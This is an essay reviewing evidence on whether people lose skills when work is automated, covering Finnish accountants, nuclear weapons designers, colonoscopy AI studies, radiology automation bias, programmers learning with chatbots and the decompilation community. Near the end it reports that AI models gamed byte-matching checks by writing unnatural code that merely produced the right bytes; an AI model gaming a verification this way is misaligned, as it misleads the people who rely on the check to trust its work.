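The accountants mentioned earlier, who lost the ability to do routine parts of their job, worked for a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed them after the company had replaced the software they relied on (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, 2018).

The software handled fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, which lose value as they age. Finnish companies can record this loss, called depreciation, differently in their accounts and tax returns, and accountants must track the difference over many years. The old software did this automatically and also filled in the tax forms.

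In 2015, the company switched to a general accounting system that automated much less. Before the switch, the accountants said which features they wanted, but they left some out because they didn't know the old software had been doing those jobs. The people choosing the new system also dropped the function that allocated the depreciation differences because they considered it a luxury. According to one accountant, it took a year for anybody to notice that no one was making the allocations.

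Before the switch, auditors and the tax office had no complaints about the software's reports, so nobody had any obvious reason to worry. The software had a built-in guide that explained the logic of its procedures, but the accountants rarely opened it. They attended seminars on changes in tax law but learned little from them, because they knew the software would handle the changes.

This should worry anyone who hopes AI systems will keep people competent by explaining their work. The explanations were available, but busy people had no reason to read them as long as the answers were right.

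The accountants did recover. They studied the regulations, copied the old tax form into a spreadsheet and worked out the rules from the software's past output. They also wrote manuals for one another and took courses. The company paid the old software's maker for advice on the hardest cases. A scientific field might have nobody to pay for such advice if all its laboratories had automated the same work at about the same time.

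The case is informative but small. Only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems, and one of them had never done the job by hand, so she had no manual skill to lose. The company used the old software for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023).

The later paper, based on 25 interviews, explains how an organisation can lose a skill without noticing. People who trust a system pay less attention to what it does, put less effort into staying competent and check its output less carefully. As their skills decline, they depend on the system more. Workers and managers may both fail to notice because the work still gets done, so asking people is a poor way to find out whether they have lost skills. In this case, the loss became apparent because the company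 took the software away.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons design is probably the closest case in science. Until the United States stopped testing in 1992, its designers could check their predictions about a device by detonating it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that much of what designers knew was tacit, so if design work stopped and they had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. They thought that a ban on testing alone could cause some of this knowledge to be lost.

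Nuclear weapon designers in the late 1980s already depended heavily on computers. Their programs had up to a million lines of code but left out some of the physics. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield, and they needed judgment to know when to believe the program. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes a designer who tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and couldn't. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers.

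Much of their work was judging things other people had made. If a part was scratched at the factory, the plant sent the laboratory a report, and a designer decided whether the scratch mattered. Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Younger designers also took their simulations and their interpretations of experiments to senior colleagues who had taken part in tests, much as a doctoral student takes results to a supervisor.

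The history of other countries' bombs gives MacKenzie and Spinardi some support. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists add that Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on it.

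Someone who takes up typing again can relearn it quickly because they remember some of it. When a laboratory's experienced staff have all died, their memories of a skill are lost, so the new staff may have to learn it almost from the beginning, using only their predecessors' documents.

But this history doesn't prove that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. The Soviet Union, devastated by war, also had to build an entire industry to make plutonium. MacKenzie acknowledges that the other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which counts against his argument. He also warns that the designers had reasons to exaggerate how much depended on their judgment, since some of them were fighting a test ban that threatened their jobs. And he thinks a crude bomb may need much less judgment than the highly refined weapons they worked on.

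### Keeping designers in practice

After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, it started a programme called stockpile stewardship. Designers study ageing weapons with supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They compare their models with records of past tests, and every year the laboratories report on whether the weapons would still work.

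In a related effort, stockpile responsiveness, designers and engineers practise the steps of developing a weapon, partly so that older staff can pass on what they know. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires an annually updated plan that covers both programmes, staffing, and readiness to test again.

Designers also now have more new work. In its 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) asked for money to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* describes early studies of further weapons, including a future warhead for submarines. Such work is probably better practice than an exercise, because somebody will have to build what they design.

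It's hard to say how much it costs to keep weapons designers competent. The Department of Energy has requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities in the 2027 financial year, but that is only a very loose upper limit, because it also covers production, secure transport and physical security, according to testimony to Congress by the head of the agency responsible for the weapons (Williams, 2026). The equipment that gives designers practice also produces information about the stockpile, so even perfect accounts couldn't cleanly separate the cost of the skill from the cost of the work.

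Nobody can say for certain whether the programmes preserve designers' judgment. The obvious check would be to have designers predict how a weapon will perform and then detonate it, but checking their judgment would be a poor reason to end the US moratorium on nuclear explosive tests, which dates from 1992. Members of Congress have discussed US testing policy in hearings on the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

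A laboratory could partly test young designers' judgment by asking them to predict the results of old weapons tests they haven't seen. Designers already require a new computer program to reproduce past results before they use it. But one designer told MacKenzie that several different models can fit the same test, and that a model that looks fine in some circumstances may be completely wrong in others. A young designer could likewise predict the old results correctly and still misjudge a warhead decades older than any the country tested.

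Even a leading opponent of nuclear testing relied on people who had done it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that Livermore told politicians it couldn't be sure of ageing weapons without tests. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, publicly disagreed and told Congress that experienced designers' judgment and remanufacturing the weapons would together be enough. His argument was reasonable while the laboratories were full of people with test experience, but a designer who started at 25 in 1987, and was just becoming useful when testing stopped, is now about 64.

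## Do doctors who work with AI get worse without it?

Testing a doctor's unaided skill is much simpler than testing a weapons designer's, because a hospital can switch the AI off for a day and count what the doctor finds. The best-studied case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

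AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves, and they usually help while they are on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. But Zhou's own hospital tried a system for three months, saw no improvement and didn't keep it.

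### A six-point drop in Poland

The main evidence that doctors get worse is the Polish study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 doctors at four clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. From then on, the clinics used AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

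The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics and for most of the doctors.

The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six). So they may have mostly missed less dangerous growths, but these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

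The doctors averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before AI arrived and 34 after. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist quoted by The Hospitalist, said his own detection rate could vary by eight percentage points or more through chance in so few examinations. That's a good reason to ignore the figures for individual doctors, but it's a weaker objection to the overall result, because chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

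Another objection is that the doctors were busier, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. But Budzyń and colleagues counted only diagnostic examinations, and they attribute most of the rise to Poland suspending its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening examinations with diagnostic ones, without working much harder.

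The suspension creates a different problem, because the patients who came off the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients were examined. Zhou thinks some differences between the two groups probably remain. The clinics also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether the doctors had started to rush.

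On AI days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without AI a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that working with AI had made the doctors worse without it, and that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance has already declined. But if that winter's patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have been low, and the AI would still have helped a little.

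Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious a few months later when they replied to letters in the journal, calling the work hypothesis-generating and saying that proper trials must establish whether the effect is real.

### No drop in Norway or Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The adjusted odds ratio for the last period compared with the first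 was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so the small decline could easily be chance. Three of the six did better in the last period than in the first, and three did worse.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of one Japanese hospital's examination rooms and followed adenoma detection rates for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the hospital's 53 doctors got no worse in the rooms without AI. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved in those rooms, and the rest stayed about the same.

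| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no novices |
| Was AI still in use when researchers measured unaided detection? | Yes, on other days | No | Yes, in other rooms |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm | Any adenoma |
| Length of study | 6 months | About 3½ years | 3 years |
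| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any bad habits the Norwegians had formed might have had time to fade. This explanation fits the Polish and Norwegian studies but not the Japanese one, in which doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI for three years.

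The studies also counted different things, which could explain part of the difference in their results. The Norwegian measure ignored polyps under 5 mm, so if AI makes doctors careless about tiny adenomas, it would miss most of the effect. The Polish study's finding that detection of advanced adenomas held steady fits this explanation. The Norwegian study also included patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the other two studies excluded. Doctors found polyps much less often in these patients.

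The experienced Norwegians may never have depended on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Some of the doctors in the trial disliked its sound signal. If the experienced Norwegians largely ignored the AI, losing it would not have made them much worse.

The results from Poland and Norway may also disagree less than they seem to. Both teams' margins of error include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a detection rate from 28% to about 24%. So the Norwegian trial is decent evidence against a drop as large as the one found in Poland, but not against a smaller drop.

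Over the three years of the Japanese study, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, and this could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial on the study, notes that it covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors at the Japanese hospital found 31 invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI and only 16 in those they examined with it. They suspect that the AI drew the doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese researchers answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably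 differed in ways nobody had measured. That is plausible, but it would mean the matching hadn't made the groups properly comparable. The trend over time in the rooms without AI could still be sound, provided the patients there didn't change much over the three years.

A decline in unaided detection is possible but far from established. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the studies inconsistent, which seems fair. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) is less careful. Its search for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI found only the Polish study, although the Norwegian trial had come out two months before the search ended.

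### Lost skill or less effort?

Budzyń and colleagues call the drop in Poland deskilling, but their explanation is that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. If the drop is real and this explanation is right, the doctors still know what an adenoma looks like.

Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, as Osmani pointed out. The hand skills discussed earlier took longer than that to fade by half, even without any practice. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so lack of practice can hardly explain the drop.

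There is some direct evidence that AI changes doctors' attention. In 2022, Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less over colonoscopy images when AI was on. In a letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching the bowel wall systematically. Doctors who pick up this habit may well keep it when they work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms (breast X-rays) detected less when they expected AI support.

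Whether a doctor missed an adenoma through lack of skill or lack of attention makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to the hospital because the remedies differ. Inattentive doctors should recover once they have a good reason to concentrate, while doctors who have lost a skill need practice to get it back. None of the three colonoscopy studies tested which of the two was responsible.

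In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish study more optimistically. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and say the Polish study shows that it is already happening. But Budzyń and colleagues found only that the doctors detected fewer adenomas, and didn't measure how well they did those other tasks.

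### When the AI is wrong

Doctors can also make mistakes because of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured this in a 2023 experiment, which Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

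Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

These figures exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. The fake AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The comparison also mixes the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice, so it doesn't show how far the radiologists fell below their unaided performance.

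A later experiment, also described by Sánchez, did make that comparison, for cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The lack of a mark apparently led them to miss cancers they could find on their own. The experiment was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

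Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat, but the course didn't fully protect them.

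Advice from humans may cause the same problem. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. AI could still make the problem much worse, because a doctor may get its advice on every patient, while hardly any doctors have a human expert advising them all day.

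### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

All the doctors in the Polish study had learned colonoscopy long before they had AI. To measure never-skilling, where people who train with AI never learn to do the work without it, researchers would have to train some beginners with AI and others without it, then test both groups with the AI off. Trials with trainees have mostly measured how they perform with AI on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that trainees detect more adenomas while AI is on, but none of the trials it covers later tested them with the AI off.

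A typical example is a randomised trial in Japan, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, in which six trainees examined 231 patients and an expert then re-examined each patient to find what the trainee had missed. The trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it. Missing fewer adenomas is better for patients, but the result doesn't show whether the trainees were learning to recognise adenomas themselves or just to look for the AI's marks.

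The Norwegian trial comes closer to testing this, because seven of its doctors had done only 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies when it began. They found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The rate was higher after removal than before AI largely because of which doctors did the most examinations in that period. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). So the AI helped while the doctors were using it, but they seem to have learned little from it that they could use on their own.

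The seven junior doctors didn't get worse either. But the first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average, and they might have been expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, the lack of change could mean that AI held them back. Other research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, in which case these doctors may have had little left to improve. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 examinations each in the final period. Since all seven had learned the basics without AI, the trial can't show what happens to someone who never works without it.

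One small study offers some evidence against the fear that working with AI makes doctors worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the result.

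In Dratsch's radiology experiment, inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. That shows why beginners need to learn to judge images for themselves, but it doesn't show that AI stops them from learning, since their inexperience came from being new to the job.

Medical students who learn from AI-written summaries have a related problem, because they can't tell which ones are bad. Sánchez cites an evaluation in which clinical experts checked GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases and judged only 56% of them good enough for teaching. Newer models would probably do better, but somebody who learned medicine some other way would still need to check their summaries.

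Surveys mostly record what doctors expect to happen. In *Training future endoscopists*, a national survey of American doctors training in gastroenterology, nearly 82% said every training programme should offer hands-on experience with AI for finding polyps. Many were already using it. But they also worried about its effect on their skills, and most thought trainees should wait until at least their second year of specialist training to use it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey of lung specialists, also covers how doctors perceive the risk. These worries deserve some weight, because trainees know which parts of the work they have stopped doing. But the accountants in Finland didn't notice what they had forgotten, and doctors could just as easily believe they have lost skills they still have.

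### From finding polyps to judging papers

Finding an adenoma is a narrow visual task, and the result can be confirmed. A doctor can remove a suspicious growth and send it to a laboratory to find out what it is. When AI marks a spot on the screen, the doctor can check it within seconds by looking more closely. A reviewer can't tell whether an AI agent chose the right control group by looking in one place, and may need to work through most of the study's reasoning.

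Diagnosing written medical cases is closer to judging research, since the doctor has to weigh evidence and defend a conclusion. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked on such cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. The two groups' median scores were almost the same (76% and 74%), although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Sánchez suggests that an AI's diagnosis is hard to use well because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. The trial didn't test that explanation, and it involved only six cases and a model now several generations old. If Sánchez is right, reviewers with an excellent AI could still be unable to tell when to believe it.

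The results on wrong advice probably apply to research more directly than the colonoscopy results do. A reviewer who reads an AI report that finds no errors in a paper before reading the paper is in much the same position as the breast-screening readers, who missed cancers they could have found because the software hadn't marked them. The reviewer can miss errors in this way on the first day with the tool, before any skill has faded.

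Long-term loss of skill would be much harder to detect in reviewers than in doctors. Even with thousands of colonoscopies, researchers can't agree on whether doctors got worse. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in doctors' detection rate from 28% to 22%, a study needs about 800 examinations before the change and 800 after it. A scientist who reviews ten papers a year would take 80 years to review the first 800. A journal could pool its reviewers, as Budzyń and colleagues pooled their doctors, but it would also have to know which papers were flawed, and there is no lab test for that as there is for polyps.

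## Do programmers who let AI write code lose the ability to check it?

Checking a program is more like judging research than finding polyps is, because the reviewer has to follow the program's logic. Researchers have also had some programmers learn with AI and others without it, then tested them all without it. Other researchers have done the same experiment with people learning mathematics, but no one has yet done it with trainee doctors.

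### Learning a new library with and without AI

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half got a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

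Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records when some might be missing. Then they all took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas, could tell what a piece of code did and could find errors in it.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d 0.738, p = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17, but this hardly changes the result. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. But AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran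 out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill most needed for checking code. This is probably because people without AI had more to debug. Half of them ran into three or more errors, while the median for the AI group was one. Some of these errors were instructive. For example, a programmer who forgets to "await" a Trio function gets a warning, and has to understand how Trio schedules its work to see why. But this result is weaker than the overall one, because Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question and the quiz had only 14 questions.

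More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them mostly junior. People at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI. Never-skilling may therefore be a risk for experts too when they learn something new, as scientists do each time their field adopts a method.

Some programmers in the AI group realised they had learned less, and said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to Trio. The Finnish accountants didn't notice what they had forgotten, but they had relied on their software for years, whereas these programmers had used the chatbot for half an hour.

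Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could watch recordings of people's screens. An employer who asks staff to keep in practice by switching AI off might have the same problem.

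### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation: had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance: asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative debugging: kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
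| Generation, then comprehension: had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation: asked for both together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about ideas and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Full delegation was the fastest approach but not the worst for learning, since the people who had AI do their debugging scored much lower. *Agents That Teach* (2026), a proposal for coding agents that help developers learn, wrongly reports that full delegation did the most damage in what is evidently the same trial.

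The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. But Shen and Tamkin assigned only whether people had AI, not how they used it, so these scores don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. A programmer who is curious, or who already knows a similar library, is more likely to ask about concepts and would probably do well on the quiz anyway. Someone who is lost may keep asking the chatbot to fix things, in which case the confusion explains both the habit and the low score.

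The comparison with the group that worked without AI is also unfair, because it sets the better half of the AI group against that whole group, whose own better half must also have scored above 67%. The 86% comes from only two people. Anthropic acknowledges that the six patterns don't establish what caused the differences in learning.

To find out whether explaining code helps people learn from it, researchers have to require some people to do it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment in which two groups of novices did the same task with the same AI model, but one group had to complete an explanation step while building the program. Both groups' programs worked equally well. When the novices later had to repair the code, the group that had explained it had a success rate 38 percentage points higher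 and failed half as often. If the groups were similar to begin with, this is much better evidence that explaining code helps than a study of people who chose to do it.

Shen and Tamkin's trial took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have grown or shrunk after a month of real work with Trio. The participants received a flat $150 and had no job that depended on learning the library. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now old, as a chatbot that people had to ask for help, whereas an agent can do the whole task from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning because they leave people even less to do, which seems likely, but the trial didn't test it.

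### What working programmers say

The trial was about learning a skill, and programmers who already have one might keep it. Anthropic (2025) asked its own staff about this, surveying 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewing 53 of them. They said they used the company's AI, Claude, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they were still doing a lot of checking. One of them estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code.

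Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. Bainbridge wrote about the same problem in automated plants, but the interviews give a better idea of how it might happen. One engineer explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the problem. Claude goes straight to the problem, so people who use it don't do that reading.

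A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might propose. Only an experienced person would have seen the danger. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they mostly used Claude where they already knew what the answer should look like, but said they would worry if they were earlier in their career.

Others were relaxed about losing skills. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. The research on relearning gives some support for this, at least for people who once had the skill. Another sometimes chose not to use Claude on problems it could easily solve, to stay in practice.

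All this is opinion from people who volunteered to answer their employer's questions, and their answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic didn't test how well they could write or review code without Claude. The study also predates much more capable models, which presumably leave engineers with even less practice.

Later studies have added more opinions of the same kind. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, found that they describe a collective loss of skill, but people who are happy with their tools have less reason to post. In *Coding With AI* (2025), practitioners report that the bottleneck is moving from writing code to reviewing it, and some think companies should test job applicants on reviewing instead of writing. That would be sensible, but applicants would still need to have learned to review code somewhere.

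Programmers usually learn to check code in a junior job. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data analysed by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025. The review warns that companies that stop hiring juniors will have no senior developers in five to ten years.

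This is a reasonable worry, but a fall of a fifth is far from no hiring at all, and 2022 was an unusually good year to look for a software job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a relative decline of 16% across the occupations most exposed to AI after allowing for shocks to individual firms, so a weak market for software companies probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Juniors who do get a job may also learn less from their colleagues. Some employees at Anthropic said junior staff now took their questions to Claude instead, although one senior engineer thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster that way.

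### How many faults do reviewers find?

A more direct approach is to give programmers faulty AI-written code and count the faults they notice. Kaufman and Murali (2026) did this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true, such as "this list is in order", and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could review a few assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program.

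A wrong assertion can look sensible. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion checks that such a pair exists, but it ignores pairs of equal numbers. If the list is 5, 5, 100 and the limit is 1, the function correctly returns yes, but the assertion rejects that answer.

Each participant judged ten assertions. They recognised 74% of the correct ones as correct, but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. The second figure is their reviewer sensitivity, the share of flawed items that a reviewer recognises as flawed. They accepted correct assertions more often than wrong ones (74% against 51%), so they weren't simply guessing, but they leaned towards accepting assertions of either kind. They were about equally confident when judging correct and wrong assertions, at roughly 4 out of 5,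 so their confidence didn't indicate when they were likely to be wrong.

Some assertions came with a plain-English explanation, also written by AI. Overall, the explanations didn't help. People made worse judgments with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

These results don't show that anyone lost a skill. Kaufman and Murali didn't compare heavy users of AI with other programmers, or AI-written assertions with human-written ones, and people may have been just as bad at checking assertions twenty years ago. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers made sure half of them were wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may not catch a larger share of them.

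Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether programmers review code more carefully when they believe AI wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools were common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages than the unlabelled ones, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length in both, which the researchers take as a sign that they read the labelled passages no more thoroughly.

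Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't count how many the reviewers found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful.

### The hobbyists who rebuilt games

A group can also lose a skill because its members stop having reasons to practise it together. Video games usually reach players as machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. For years, hobbyists have figured out how old games work through matching decompilation, which Read Only Memo describes as writing source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. A medium-sized game took a team of volunteers years.

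The work was hard to learn, even for professionals. One programmer, who knew C, learned by contributing to one of these projects. He told Read Only Memo that he had not been an expert before he joined, and that the documentation was sparse and sometimes cryptic.

Since 2024, the site decomp.dev had tracked how much of each game volunteers had matched in these projects. On 15 October 2026 its founder, Luke Street, announced that it was closing, as GamesRadar+ reported in *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*. AI agents had become very good at the work. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a developer who used them to rebuild a 2009 Call of Duty game, and 83% of the rebuilt game's functions now match the original.

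*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes at length Street's complaint, which is mostly about how people behave. Street says people copied projects that volunteers were still working on and had AI "finish" them, or raced to release versions that barely worked. The percentages had been a way to keep volunteers motivated when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but with AI the whole thing had become "a hollow numbers game".

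Anyone can verify a match by having a computer compare the bytes, much as a proof checker confirms a proof. But a developer quoted by the programmer Simon Willison points out that a good match should also look like code a programmer of the time would plausibly have written. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that Street found AI models in early 2026 often cheated by writing code that produced the right bytes but that no game developer would have written. Only a person who knows the craft would object to such code. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Street also said the point of decompilation had always been to learn how the games worked, and complained that people now used the word for quick AI-made versions they didn't understand.

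This case is easy to overstate, because nobody has shown that the volunteers have become less skilled. The site has closed its public index and stopped taking new projects, but it still tracks the old ones. Street, who ran it alone, doesn't think AI is the problem in itself and says the new attention also brought some sincere contributors. In June, a hobbyist who had started with no experience of decompilation announced a site that teaches it (jackpriceburns, *Show HN*).

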